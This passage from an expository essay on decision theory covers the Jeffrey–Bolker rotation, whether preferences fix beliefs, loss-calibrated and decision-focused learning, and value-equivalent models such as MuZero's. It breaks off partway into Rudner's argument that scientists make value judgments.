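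Some people see the absence of basic prizes as an advantage. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, doubts that people have utilities for complete worlds, but finds it easier to believe that they have expectations about particular events. He imagines someone who gains 10 if she ever presses a button and loses 10 if she never does. No program can compute the utility of a whole history by reading it day by day, because a history without a press so far could still contain one later. But if she thinks she has a 0.9 probability of eventually pressing it, she can calculate an expected utility of 8 today and revise it tomorrow. A reviewer of the post doubted that anyone needs utilities like this one, and thought Jeffrey's theory gave only a hint of how an agent should carry over her values when she adopts new concepts.

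### The Jeffrey–Bolker rotation

Jeffrey's agent has fewer preferences than Savage's, so they fix less about her. To see how much less, multiply the probability of each event by its utility:

Q(E) = P(E) × V(E)

Both P and Q are additive, which means that the value for "A or B" is the sum of the values for A and B when the two exclude each other. Any fixed mixture of P and Q is additive too. So take four constants and define

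P'(E) = aP(E) + bQ(E)

Q'(E) = dP(E) + cQ(E)

Substituting P(E)V(E) for Q(E), and then dividing Q' by P' to get a new utility, gives

P'(E) = P(E)(a + bV(E))

V'(E) = (cV(E) + d) / (a + bV(E))

P' is a proper probability function if a + bV(E) is positive for every event and the constants make the total come to 1. To check that preferences survive, subtract the new utility of B from that of A:

V'(A) − V'(B) = (ac − bd)(V(A) − V(B)) / [(a + bV(A))(a + bV(B))]

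If ac − bd is positive, everything on the right apart from V(A) − V(B) is positive, so the new utilities rank A and B in the same order as the old ones. Bolker proved that no other changes to P and V preserve all of the agent's preferences.

If b is 0, only the zero and unit of the utility scale change. Otherwise the probabilities change as well. The transformation is called the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation because, on a graph with P on one axis and Q on the other, it turns or slants the axes without changing the order of the events' directions.

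Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who study the theory of rational agents, give the example of a traveller at a fork. In one possible world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In the other, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. She hasn't decided which way to go, and she thinks the four combinations of world and path are equally likely. This example uses a = 1, b = 0.5, c = 1 and d = 0.

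| Case | Old probability | Old utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to the golden city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Left, to the swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| Right, to the badlands | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Right, to the village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |

The left path's utility changes from 0.25 to 0.22, and the right path's from −0.25 to −0.29, so she goes left on either description. But the new traveller is more optimistic and more afraid of the bandits. We can't tell from her preferences between events whether she is hopeful and fearful or moderate in both respects.

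Her choice of path has also become evidence about the world. On the old description, each world has a probability of 1/2 whichever way she goes. On the new one, the world with the golden city has a probability of 0.375/0.5625 = 0.67 if she goes left, but 0.125/0.4375 = 0.29 if she goes right.

Many decision theorists will object that an agent should consider what her act will cause, and ignore what it merely indicates. Broome discusses the standard example, in which two people who think alike each decide whether to act nicely or nastily. Acting nastily earns more whatever the other person does, but acting nicely is better news, because it indicates that the other person will probably act nicely too. Jeffrey's theory therefore ranks the nice act higher. Broome thinks this ranking is mistaken about what to do, but sensible about what would be good to learn.

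The two descriptions of a traveller can lead to different choices if she evaluates acts by their effects. Suppose the left path is worth 1 in one world and −0.9 in the other, and the right path is worth 0 in both. If all four combinations of path and world are equally likely, going left is worth 0.05 and is the better choice. The same rotation changes the utilities of the left path to 0.67 and −1.64, and the probabilities of the two worlds to 0.62 and 0.38. On Jeffrey's formula the left path is still worth about 0.05. But if she uses 0.62 and 0.38 for both paths, reasoning that her choice can't affect which world she is in, the left path is worth −0.21 and she goes right.

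So a traveller who is sure that the paths have no bearing on the worlds can reject the second description, but she does so by appealing to that belief. This suits Joyce (1999), who wants conditions on belief as well as on preference. Someone who accepts only preferences as evidence can't use her belief to reject the description.

### Probability as how much one cares

Vladimir Nesov, who described the rotation in a 2009 post, concluded that nothing about P makes it inherently a matter of belief. P and Q can even trade places. For the grower whose harvest is worth 20 with frost and 100 without, and whose probability of frost is 0.30, Q is 6 with frost and 70 without. Dividing these values by their total gives probabilities of 0.08 and 0.92. If we pair those with utilities of −1/20 and −1/100, her preferences between events stay the same, but her probability of frost drops from 0.30 to 0.08.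 Nesov inferred that choosing a prior is part of working out what someone wants.

In the same year as Nesov's post, Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, compared four accounts of the weights that an agent gives to possible worlds before she has observed anything:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one she is in.
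- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real they are.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much she cares about each.

He thought the first three accounts were troubled by the fact that the weights have to be somewhat arbitrary. It is hard to see how an arbitrary number could be a belief formed in total ignorance or a fact about reality. He leaned towards the last account because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

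A commenter asked why, in that case, he shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out as he would like. Dai answered that people can't choose what they care about in this way. If you wouldn't put all your money into lottery tickets even after hearing a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, you probably already care more about worlds with simple laws. This fairly describes most people, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with someone who does buy the tickets. The ordinary view is that she has misjudged her chances, while Dai's view implies that she cares unusually much about the worlds in which she wins.

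Some defenders of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics have made a similar proposal. In their view, every outcome of a measurement happens on some branch, so there is nothing to be uncertain about, and the probabilities in the theory measure how much a rational agent cares about each branch. This makes it harder to argue that her weights must match the usual quantum probabilities. The argument depends on an axiom that she should be indifferent to how a measurement is carried out, which is less obvious for weights of caring than for degrees of uncertainty.

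The idea that values can stand in for probabilities is most persuasive in cases of copying and memory loss. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each awakening. Philosophers have mostly defended 1/2 or 1/3 as the probability she should give to heads when she wakes.

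Matolcsi shows that her betting odds depend on what she is betting for. If she bets money at every awakening, she breaks even by winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails, which gives odds of 1/3. Now suppose that each time she wakes she can choose between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate with an independent chance p. If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, she is again indifferent at p = 1/3. But if repeating an experience she has forgotten adds nothing, only the chance of at least one chocolate matters. Betting on heads gives her a 1/2 chance. The alternative gives her

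½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²)

and the two are equal when p² − 3p + 1 = 0, or p ≈ 0.38. Her "probability" of heads has changed because she values a second chocolate differently.

Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, from 2011, addresses what Sleeping Beauty should do when she wakes, without settling what probability she should give to tails. Suppose she can pay x at each awakening for a ticket that returns $1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings, her expected gain is ½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x), and she should buy when x is below 2/3. If she cares about her average winnings per awakening, it is ½(−x) + ½(1 − x), and she should buy only when x is below 1/2. With either preference, she accepts the same facts about the coin and the experiment, so the bets differ only because of what she values, even though they look like the bets of people who disagree about the probability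 of tails.

These results don't carry over easily to the frost example, because the grower wakes up once, remembers yesterday, and loses one crop. Matolcsi himself still uses probabilities for ordinary questions like the weather, and gives them up only for questions about copies, simulations and the supernatural.

### Preferences written as a probability distribution

Active inference, a theory of the brain and behaviour developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, also writes preferences in the language of probability. The agent has a distribution over what she predicts she will observe if she follows a given plan, and another, C, over what she would like to observe. She picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

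G = −(average of ln C(observation)) − (expected information gain)

The average uses her predictions, so ln C serves as a utility. If C gives 0.9 to a warm greenhouse and 0.1 to a cold one, the warm greenhouse's utility is higher by ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, or about 2.2.

Active inference writes both beliefs and preferences as probability distributions, but the two have different functions. An agent who swapped them, and predicted whatever she wanted, would behave differently. So active inference doesn't show that the division between beliefs and preferences is arbitrary in the way the rotation seems to.

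The notation also isn't always equivalent to expected utility. Suppose the agent can see the temperature directly, and temperature is all that matters. A plan that guarantees warmth has G = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. A plan that leads to warmth 90% of the time has an average −ln C of 0.325 and an expected information gain of 0.325, so its G is 0. She prefers this second plan, which might leave the greenhouse cold, because its results match C exactly. An agent who maximised the average of ln C would choose guaranteed warmth.

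### How far probabilities can move

The rotation makes only some probability functions acceptable, because a + bV(E) must be positive, which limits b. The limits are tighter when the agent's utilities cover a wider range. If the average utility of everything is set at 0, then a = 1. The traveller's utilities run from −1 to 1, so b must lie between −1 and 1, and the probability that she goes left can be anything between 0.375 and 0.625. If she could also imagine extremely unlikely outcomes worth 10 and −10, b would have to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the probability of going left between 0.4875 and 0.5125.

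If her utilities have no upper or lower limit, b must be 0, so the rotation is impossible and her preferences determine her probabilities uniquely, even in Jeffrey's theory. Savage's theory does not allow such utilities. In his theory an agent can attach any prize to any state, so she could build a gamble with infinite expected utility, such as one with utility 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Jeffrey's agent avoids this problem because she can't assign probabilities to prizes at will.

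This answers the rotation only for agents whose utilities are unbounded in both directions, and it is hard to tell who they are. These agents have no best or worst prospect, but Broome notes that the same is true of some agents with bounded utilities. Jeffrey found a condition that identifies these agents exactly, but Broome describes it as intuitively opaque, and few people's choices about orchards or holidays could show that they satisfy it.

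Events of average value also keep their probabilities. If the agent would be neither pleased nor sorry to learn that E is true, V(E) equals the average, so a + bV(E) = 1 and P'(E) = P(E). In the traveller's case, each world has an average utility of 0, so both worlds still have a probability of 1/2 on the new description. More generally, if two events are equally good, a + bV is the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities can't change.

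Preferences therefore determine many of a person's beliefs, including beliefs about coins and distant planets if the person doesn't care about them. The ambiguity affects beliefs about whatever would be good or bad news, like frost, and those are usually the beliefs that decisions depend on.

Watching someone learn by Bayes' rule doesn't reveal which probabilities are really hers, because rotating and updating give the same result in either order. Suppose the traveller learns that she is in the world with the golden city. On the old description, going left now has a probability of 0.5, which rotating multiplies by 1.5 to give 0.75. If we rotate first, the two remaining cases have probabilities of 0.375 and 0.125, and dividing 0.375 by their total of 0.5 also gives 0.75. However much she learns, both descriptions follow Bayes' rule and agree about all her preferences.

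The rotation also matters for groups, as shown by Broome's main subject, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person and society as a whole have orderly preferences, and that society prefers whatever everyone prefers. In the usual theories, everyone must then agree about probabilities, and social utility is a sum of individual utilities. In Jeffrey's theory, social utility can be such a sum exactly when each person's probabilities can be rotated so that they all agree. Two citizens who seem to disagree about the facts could then count as agreeing about them but wanting slightly different things.

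This is a problem for a government that wants to respect what people want without deferring to their mistaken beliefs. Broome has defended that policy, but he takes seriously the objection that it requires a way to separate wants from beliefs, which preferences alone may not provide.

### Whether preferences define beliefs

This matters less if preferences aren't our only evidence about what someone believes. The physicist E. T. Jaynes derived the usual rules for combining probabilities from requirements that don't mention preferences. Degrees of plausibility must be real numbers, they must agree roughly with common sense, and different valid ways of working one out must give the same answer. Jaynes acknowledged, though, that decision theory treats probabilities and utilities on an equal footing.

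Jaynes's argument gives an agent a reason to follow the probability rules even if she has nothing to decide, but P and P' both obey those rules, so following them doesn't determine which of the traveller's two descriptions is right. To choose between them, we can use his further requirement that equivalent states of knowledge get equal probabilities. If the traveller knows nothing that favours any of the four cases, each must have a probability of 1/4, however much she fears the bandits. Proper scoring rules, which compare her forecasts with what happens, provide another standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on what she wants.

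Both are standards for what she ought to believe. An observer can learn what she does believe from the many effects of belief other than choice. Christensen lists several. A person becomes more afraid as he grows more confident that a stranger is in the house. An athlete performs badly because he expects to fail. Patients who are confident that they have taken an effective medicine often improve, and nobody would explain this by their preferences among bets. Belief in the stranger produces both the fear and a willingness to bet that he is there. If the belief were only a disposition to bet, we would have no explanation for why the two go together.

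He also argues that a being could represent the world in degrees, on the basis of evidence, without preferring anything to anything else. We can imagine gradually ceasing to care about anything, and it doesn't seem that our beliefs would vanish as a result. If he is right, beliefs can't be defined by preferences. But fear and athletic performance are rough measures of belief, and are unlikely to distinguish a probability of 0.25 from one of 0.375.

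Christensen still sees a connection between beliefs and preferences, but he thinks it is a requirement of rationality. A person who is more confident in B than in A should prefer a prize that depends on B to the same prize depending on A. If she doesn't, she still has the belief but is acting badly on it. He hoped to combine this requirement with a representation theorem to show that rational degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability.

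Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reply that this last step fails. Savage's theorem guarantees only one *probability* function that fits the agent's preferences, and many other functions rank events in the same order. For example, if we replace each probability p below 1 with

f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2

then 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 8. These numbers break the rules of probability, but a person who had them as degrees of confidence would still prefer to bet on whatever she was more confident of.

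The philosopher Lyle Zynda's solution was that only the order is real, so p and f(p) describe the same state of mind. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. On Zynda's view, a person can think one thing more likely than another, but not *much* more likely. Yet the size of the difference seems to affect how long people deliberate, and whether habit can lead them to choose the less likely option.

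They argue more broadly that someone can be described as maximising expected utility without actually doing so. Similarly, a cash machine could be represented as a tireless human bank teller, though it is only a machine. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. The theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before, which would not match his new beliefs and desires.

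A defender of the preference view could answer that such a Holmes is impossible, because beliefs and desires must produce matching preferences. Meacham and Weisberg ask whether this is meant as a psychological claim. If so, a lot of evidence contradicts it. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but won't make the same trip to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although the saving is $10 in both cases. Experiments have also found that people regularly violate the axioms themselves, including the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

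The alternative is to define "belief" as whatever probability function the theorem yields. Nobody can refute a definition, but this one has awkward results. Nearly everyone's preferences violate the axioms, so almost nobody would have beliefs. Anyone whose preferences satisfied the axioms would maximise expected utility automatically, so advising her to do it would be pointless.

Economists who only want to predict choices can accept all of this. For them it doesn't matter whether the grower's probability of frost is 0.30 or 0.08, as long as the number comes with utilities that fit her behaviour. It does matter to a neighbour who wants to learn about the weather from her. He can find out which probability she holds by asking what she saw when she looked at the sky, which the economists' method leaves out.

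## The case for building beliefs around the decision

The argument for fitting beliefs to the evidence first assumes that the agent can finish the calculation, and often she can't. If frost depends on 30 factors, each of which may be present or absent, there are more than a billion combinations, and Bayes' rule may require her to add up a probability for every one. In practice she has to replace the posterior with a simpler approximation, which will be wrong in some places. Some statisticians and computer scientists think her utilities should determine where those errors fall.

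Suppose a grower can pay 10 units to heat her crop and prevent a frost loss of 100, a cost–loss ratio of 0.1. She does best to light her heaters whenever the probability of frost is above 0.1. If she thinks it is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, the error costs her nothing, because she lights them either way. If she thinks it is 0.12 when it is really 0.08, an error a tenth as large, she pays 10 units to avoid an expected loss of 8. A neighbour with a ratio of 0.7 would lose money only from the first error, which would lead him to pay 70 units to avoid an expected loss of 50. A forecaster who has time to correct only one of these errors therefore needs to know which grower will use the forecast.

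### The overheating reactor

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues give the example of an operator who doesn't know the exact temperature of a nuclear plant. She can shut it down at a moderate cost, or keep it running and risk a meltdown if the temperature is above a critical level. Her posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one near the critical level. She wants to replace it with a single bell curve.

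Suppose there is a 90% chance that the temperature is around 300 degrees, with a standard deviation of 10, and a 10% chance that it is around 365, with a standard deviation of 5. The critical level is 350. A meltdown would mean a loss of 100, and shutting down means a loss of 5. Keeping the plant running has an expected loss of about 10, so she should shut it down.

| Bell curve | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of being above 350 | Decision |
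|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the main peak | 300 | 10 | Under one in a million | Keep running |
| Matches the posterior's mean and variance | 306.5 | 21.7 | 2.3% | Keep running |
| Chosen for the decision | 306.5 | 30 | 7% | Shut down |

The top two curves come from the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(θ) × ln(p(θ)/q(θ))

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so there are two ways to minimise it. KL(q‖p) is large when q puts probability on temperatures that are very unlikely under p, so the bell curve that minimises it stays on the main peak and avoids the gap between the peaks. KL(p‖q) is large when q puts very little probability on temperatures that are possible under p, so the curve that minimises it stretches towards the hot peak, but it still puts too little probability above 350.

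Lacoste-Julien and colleagues propose to judge an approximation by the decision it leads to:

d(p, q) = R_p(h_q) − R_p(h_p)

Here h_q is the best act according to the approximation q, h_p is the best act according to the true posterior p, and R_p is the expected loss under p. The top two curves have a d of 10 − 5 = 5, and the bottom one has a d of 0. Infinitely many other curves also have a d of 0, because any curve that puts more than 5% of its probability above 350 will lead her to shut the plant down. Choosing an approximation this way is called loss-calibrated inference.

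The bottom curve describes the temperature poorly. It gives an 11% chance that the plant is below 270 degrees, but the posterior gives about 0.1%. If the operator later needs to know whether the plant is too cold, this curve will mislead her more than either of the others.

Ordinary accuracy turns out to be a special case of d. Suppose the operator's only task is to report a distribution h for the temperature, and her loss is −ln h(θ) when the temperature turns out to be θ. The best report for someone who believes q is q itself, so

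d(p, q) = −Σ p(θ) ln q(θ) + Σ p(θ) ln p(θ) = KL(p‖q)

Someone who minimises KL(p‖q) is therefore already fitting her beliefs to a decision about what to report. This makes it harder to argue that a general-purpose approximation is neutral between uses. Such an approximation may still be the sensible choice when nobody knows how it will be used, and Lacoste-Julien and colleagues accept that it probably is.

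Calculating d requires the posterior that the operator was trying to avoid computing, so the paper offers a practical algorithm that alternates between fitting q to the posterior multiplied by the utility of the current act and using this q to find a better act. This product is the same kind of blend as Nesov's Q, so q no longer represents only the operator's beliefs about the temperature. In the paper's classification experiments, the method improved on a standard approximation, and the advantage was larger when one kind of mistake was penalized more heavily than the other.

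### Correcting the decision instead

Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, agree that approximate posteriors lead to bad decisions, but they prefer to keep a general-purpose approximation and change how the agent acts on it. Loss-calibrated inference takes a lot of computing and requires the user to know the loss before starting, and they describe its gains in practice as "typically meagre".

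A grower sells peaches at a market. Each crate she is short costs her nine times as much as each crate left unsold, so she should stock the 90th percentile of demand. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 crates and a standard deviation of 10, that is 112.8 crates. Common approximations understate the spread. If her approximation has a standard deviation of 7, its 90th percentile is only 109. But once she notices that she runs short too often, she can stock the 97th percentile of the same faulty distribution, which is about 113.

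Kuśmierczyk and colleagues train a small neural network to make corrections like this one. The network takes the percentiles of the approximate distribution and outputs a decision, and a penalty keeps that decision close to the textbook rule's decision unless the data support departing from it. A user with a new loss has to retrain only the network. The method clearly did better than loss-calibrated inference in some of their tests.

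Their method keeps utilities out of the posterior, but it can't recover information that the approximation has lost. The bell curve centred on 300 degrees is the same whether or not the posterior had a hot peak. In Blackwell's terms, the curve is a garbling of the posterior, and no rule that uses only the curve can distinguish a dangerous plant from a safe one. The network also has to learn from past cases with known outcomes. A market stall provides these every week, but a reactor operator can't let meltdowns happen in order to train the network.

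### Close forecasts and good decisions

Many organisations use one program to forecast quantities such as travel times, and another to choose a plan based on the forecasts. The usual method trains the forecasting model to be as accurate as possible, whereas decision-focused learning trains it to make forecasts that lead to good plans.

Suppose that two routes really cost 10 and 11.

| Forecast costs | Total squared error | Route chosen | Regret |
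|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9 and 10.8 | 0.85 | The one that costs 11 | 1 |
| 5 and 15 | 41 | The one that costs 10 | 0 |

A model trained on squared error would strongly prefer the forecast that picks the wrong route. Decision-focused learning uses the regret instead:

regret = (true cost of the plan chosen using the forecast) − (true cost of the best plan)

Forecasts that are accurate enough do guarantee a good decision. In this example the regret can't exceed the sum of the two forecast errors, which was 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 for the close forecast. If the errors had added up to less than 1, the driver would have taken the better route.

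Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, describes a driver choosing between a route that always costs 1 and another whose cost depends on x, a measure of conditions such as the weather. The driver should switch routes when x is about 1. If she predicts the second route's cost with the straight line that best fits the past data, she will switch at 4, because that line is fitted to costs over the whole range of x. Another line fits the data much worse but would have her switch in nearly the right place. Liu adds that the driver should collect most of her data near the switching point. When x is above 4, the right choice is already clear, so more data there would improve her predictions but not her decisions.

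Training on regret is difficult, however. Most training methods gradually adjust a model in whichever direction reduces its error, but a small adjustment in any direction usually leaves regret unchanged. The driver takes the same route as long as its forecast stays below the forecast for the other route, and regret jumps when the forecasts cross. Researchers therefore use smoother substitutes for regret. Even then, the computer may have to solve a large planning problem for every training example, which is slow.

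*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) shows that, for sufficiently regular problems, training a model to reduce regret makes the same adjustment as training it to reduce squared error, but leaves out the part that can't affect the decision.

The decision also determines what the model needs to predict. The driver needs only the average cost of each route, because she wants the lowest average total, while the peach seller needs a percentile of demand. Liu reports counterexamples with several products in which no choice of one demand figure per product leads to the best order, so in those cases the seller needs the whole distribution.

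The mismatch between accuracy and decision quality is common in practice. In the experiments in *Autocorrelated Optimize-via-Estimate* (2026), on both simulated and real data, the most accurate model often didn't have the lowest regret, and the model that did sometimes had twice the prediction error. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites studies in which decision-focused learning improved inventory management over several periods and the allocation of healthcare supplies.

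### When estimating first does better

Training on regret can hurt when the model is well-specified, meaning that the family of models contains the true process, even though regret is what the decision-maker cares about. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*.

One way to choose a model from a family is to pick the one that makes the data most probable, and then find the best decision according to that model. Another, the integrated method, picks the model whose recommended decision would have led to the smallest loss on past data.

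Suppose the peach seller knows that demand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, but doesn't know the mean, which is really 100. If she estimates first, she averages past demand and adds 12.8 to reach the 90th percentile. With 100 days of data, her order will typically be off by about 1 crate. If she uses the integrated method, she picks the mean whose recommended order would have cost her the least over those days, which amounts to ordering enough to cover demand on 90% of them. This order depends mainly on how many days were unusually busy and makes little use of the rest of the data, so it will typically be off by about 1.7 crates. The cost of a small error grows with its square, so her average regret is about three times as large with the integrated method.

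The theorem says that the same ordering holds generally, provided that:

- the family contains the true process, and there is plenty of data
- the costs and the models vary smoothly enough, and there is a single best decision
- the family has no more adjustable parameters than the decision has

Under these conditions, the regret of both methods shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. But estimating first is better in the limit of large samples, because its regret is no more likely than the integrated method's to exceed any given level.

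The proof relies on the fact that costs are nearly flat around the best decision. If θ₀ is the true parameter and θ̂ is the estimate, then with one parameter

regret ≈ ½H(θ̂ − θ₀)²

The costs determine H, but H is the same for both methods, so the method that estimates θ more accurately is better. The Cramér–Rao bound implies that with enough data this is maximum likelihood, which picks the θ that makes the data most probable. Using the costs to estimate θ makes the estimate noisier.

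*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) describes a related result by Hu and colleagues for linear problems, such as choosing between routes. If the model is well-specified and near-ties between plans are rare enough, estimating first can make regret fall faster as data accumulate.

The ranking of the two methods reverses when the model is misspecified. Suppose the standard deviation of demand is really 20, but the peach seller still assumes 10. If she estimates first, she will find the correct mean of 100 but order 112.8 crates, however much data she has. The best order is 125.6. The integrated method will eventually lead her to order 125.6, but only by giving her a false mean of 112.8, which offsets her error about the standard deviation.

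Her new belief could do harm if she shared it. Suppose another seller has the opposite costs and should stock the 10th percentile, which is 74.4 crates. If he makes the same mistake about the spread but uses the true mean of 100, he will order 87.2 crates, which is 12.8 too many. If he uses her mean of 112.8, which corrects her own order, he will order 100 crates and his error will double to 25.6.

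Elmachtoub and colleagues also consider a method with no model, which simply repeats whatever decision would have worked best in the past. With enough data, this method does at least as well as the other two when the model is misspecified. So their theorem is as much a reason for someone with a bad model to drop explicit beliefs as to fit them to her decision. But the method is hard to use when the best decision depends on circumstances that change from day to day.

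### How wrong the model has to be

In *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) show that with limited data, estimating first can still be better than the integrated method when the model is nearly right. They call the 2023 result "discontinuous" because the ordering of the two methods reverses as soon as the model is even infinitesimally wrong. Since hardly any model is exactly right, that theorem alone might seem to favour the integrated method almost always.

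Suppose the standard deviation of demand is 11, but the peach seller assumes it is 10. If she estimates first, her order will be too low by 1.3 crates on average, in addition to the random error from her limited data. The integrated method removes this shortfall but has a larger random error. Here are the average squared errors in her order.

| Days of data | Estimate first | Integrated |
|---|---|---|
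| 100 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The integrated method becomes better after about 140 days. In general, random error shrinks as data accumulate, but error from a bad model remains.

Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, found that estimating first is best when the model's error is much smaller than the noise in the data. When the error is much larger, the integrated method is better than estimating first, and using no model is better still. When the two are about equal, which they consider the most relevant case, no method is always best. The kind of error also matters, since some model errors barely affect the decision.

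A forecaster can't easily tell which of these cases she is in, because she doesn't know the true process. She can hold back some of her data and check which method would have made better decisions on it, but only for decisions where she already knows how bad each mistake would be.

### Models that are right only about value

An agent that acts repeatedly can build its whole picture of the world around its goals. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn rewards. Some of these programs learn a model that predicts where each act will lead and what reward it will bring, and use it to plan. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the model only has to be right about what the planning uses.

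A policy is a rule for choosing acts. To evaluate one, a planner gives each state s a provisional value v(s), and then repeatedly updates it:

new v(s) = average of [reward + γ × v(next state)]

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A planner that evaluates policies this way uses the model only to calculate the average value of the states an act might lead to. Suppose an act leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A is worth 10, B is worth 0, and a third state, C, is worth 5. A model in which the act always leads to C is wrong every time, but it gives the same average value, 5. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they give the same updates for all of them. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that, for planning a single step ahead, a model without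 randomness can be enough even in a random world.

If the agent's goals change so that A is worth only 4, the true average falls to 2, but the false model still gives 5. Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of equivalent models can shrink but never grow as the planner adds policies and value functions. With enough of them, only the true model is left. For example, if the rewards are known, a model of a world with ten states and two possible acts has 180 numbers to determine. If the model has to be right about both acts for five independent value functions, at most 100 of those numbers are still free. If it has to be right for ten, none are.

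They also proved that the usual way of fitting a model, by making the observed transitions as probable as possible, can miss an available value-equivalent model. This matters when the program is too small to represent the true model.

The best-known program of this kind is Google DeepMind's MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level and set records on Atari video games. Its model predicts the reward, the value of the position and the moves that MuZero's search would select, but not the next board or screen. In training, MuZero runs the model through the acts from a stretch of real play and adjusts it to improve these predictions at each step. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets this training as a way to approximate a value-equivalent model.

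He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well such models evaluate policies. They trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The models were very accurate over a few steps of the agent's own behaviour, but less accurate further ahead and for sequences of actions the agent was unlikely to choose.

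In the two control tasks, models from early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the policies the same agent learned later. An agent can't find a better policy by planning if its model doesn't show that the policy is better. When He and colleagues made the agents search without favouring their usual moves, planning with the learned model failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. MuZero normally avoids this problem because its search favours moves it already tends to make, and its model is most accurate about those.

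These results suggest that a model built around an agent's current behaviour is poor at predicting what would happen if the agent behaved differently. But He and colleagues didn't run the same tests on models trained to predict the screen. Those models would also have had little data on unusual actions, so it isn't clear how much of the failure comes from training on value.

*VPFlow* (2026) compares training a model to predict states with training it to predict their value, on tasks where a program has to reach goals after learning from recordings of exploratory play. Over 16 steps, the model trained to predict value predicted its future state much less accurately, but it predicted the value of that state more accurately and reached the goal. A model trained to predict states has to learn every route in the recordings, including those that lead nowhere useful.

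### Planning around a few obstacles

People also seem to leave out much of what they could represent. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) studied this in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, using mazes in which participants moved a circle to a goal with arrow keys. Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with black walls in the centre and, in the original experiments, seven blue obstacles (*How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*).

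Their theory is that people choose a simplified picture of the maze by weighing two things:

value of a picture = value of the plan it leads to − cost of keeping it in mind

Suppose including an obstacle in the picture takes as much effort as walking one extra step. Someone who ignores an obstacle that blocks her path may have to take a four-step detour, so that obstacle is worth including. An obstacle in a far corner would add to the effort without changing her plan, so she should leave it out.

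In some of the experiments, the researchers hid the obstacles and asked people how aware they had been of each one. In others, people had to move the pointer over an obstacle to reveal it. People tended to notice the obstacles that should matter to their plans according to the theory, and to overlook others that were equally visible.

The maze theory describes a milder way to build beliefs around a decision than the reactor operator's. Her bell curve gave wrong probabilities for the temperature, while people in the maze theory leave out some obstacles but don't move the ones they keep. This resembles Bradley's advice about the dust storm on Mars.

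The theory has a gap, because a person would seem to need a plan for the full maze to know which obstacles she can ignore. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, suggest how people avoid this. On their account, a person starts by imagining a path with hardly any obstacles in mind. She looks at the part of the maze the path is about to enter, adds any obstacle in the way to those she has in mind, and continues, so she never has to work out how much an obstacle matters before noticing it.

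The model only ever represents a small share of the objects in front of it, but it still makes useful predictions. It assumes that the person can look at the maze again whenever her imagined path reaches a new part of it, whereas a grower who didn't check the thermometer last night can't go back and check it.

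## Whether scientists can report probabilities and leave the values to others

A peach seller knows what her estimate of demand is for, so she can err in whichever direction suits her order. Scientists usually publish for people they will never meet. A toxicologist's finding about a chemical may reach a regulator, a manufacturer and a worried parent, who will each use it differently. If the toxicologist gave them all the same probability, each could judge how bad a mistake would be, but some philosophers doubt that she can give one without making such judgments herself.

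### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began by setting aside some weaker arguments for his title. Scientists think science is worth doing, choose which problems to study, and bring their prejudices into the laboratory. But the first two judgments come before the research starts, and prejudice is a failing that a good scientist tries to overcome. Rudner wanted to show that even a perfect scientist makes value judgments in the course of her work. He reasoned as follows:

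1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely.
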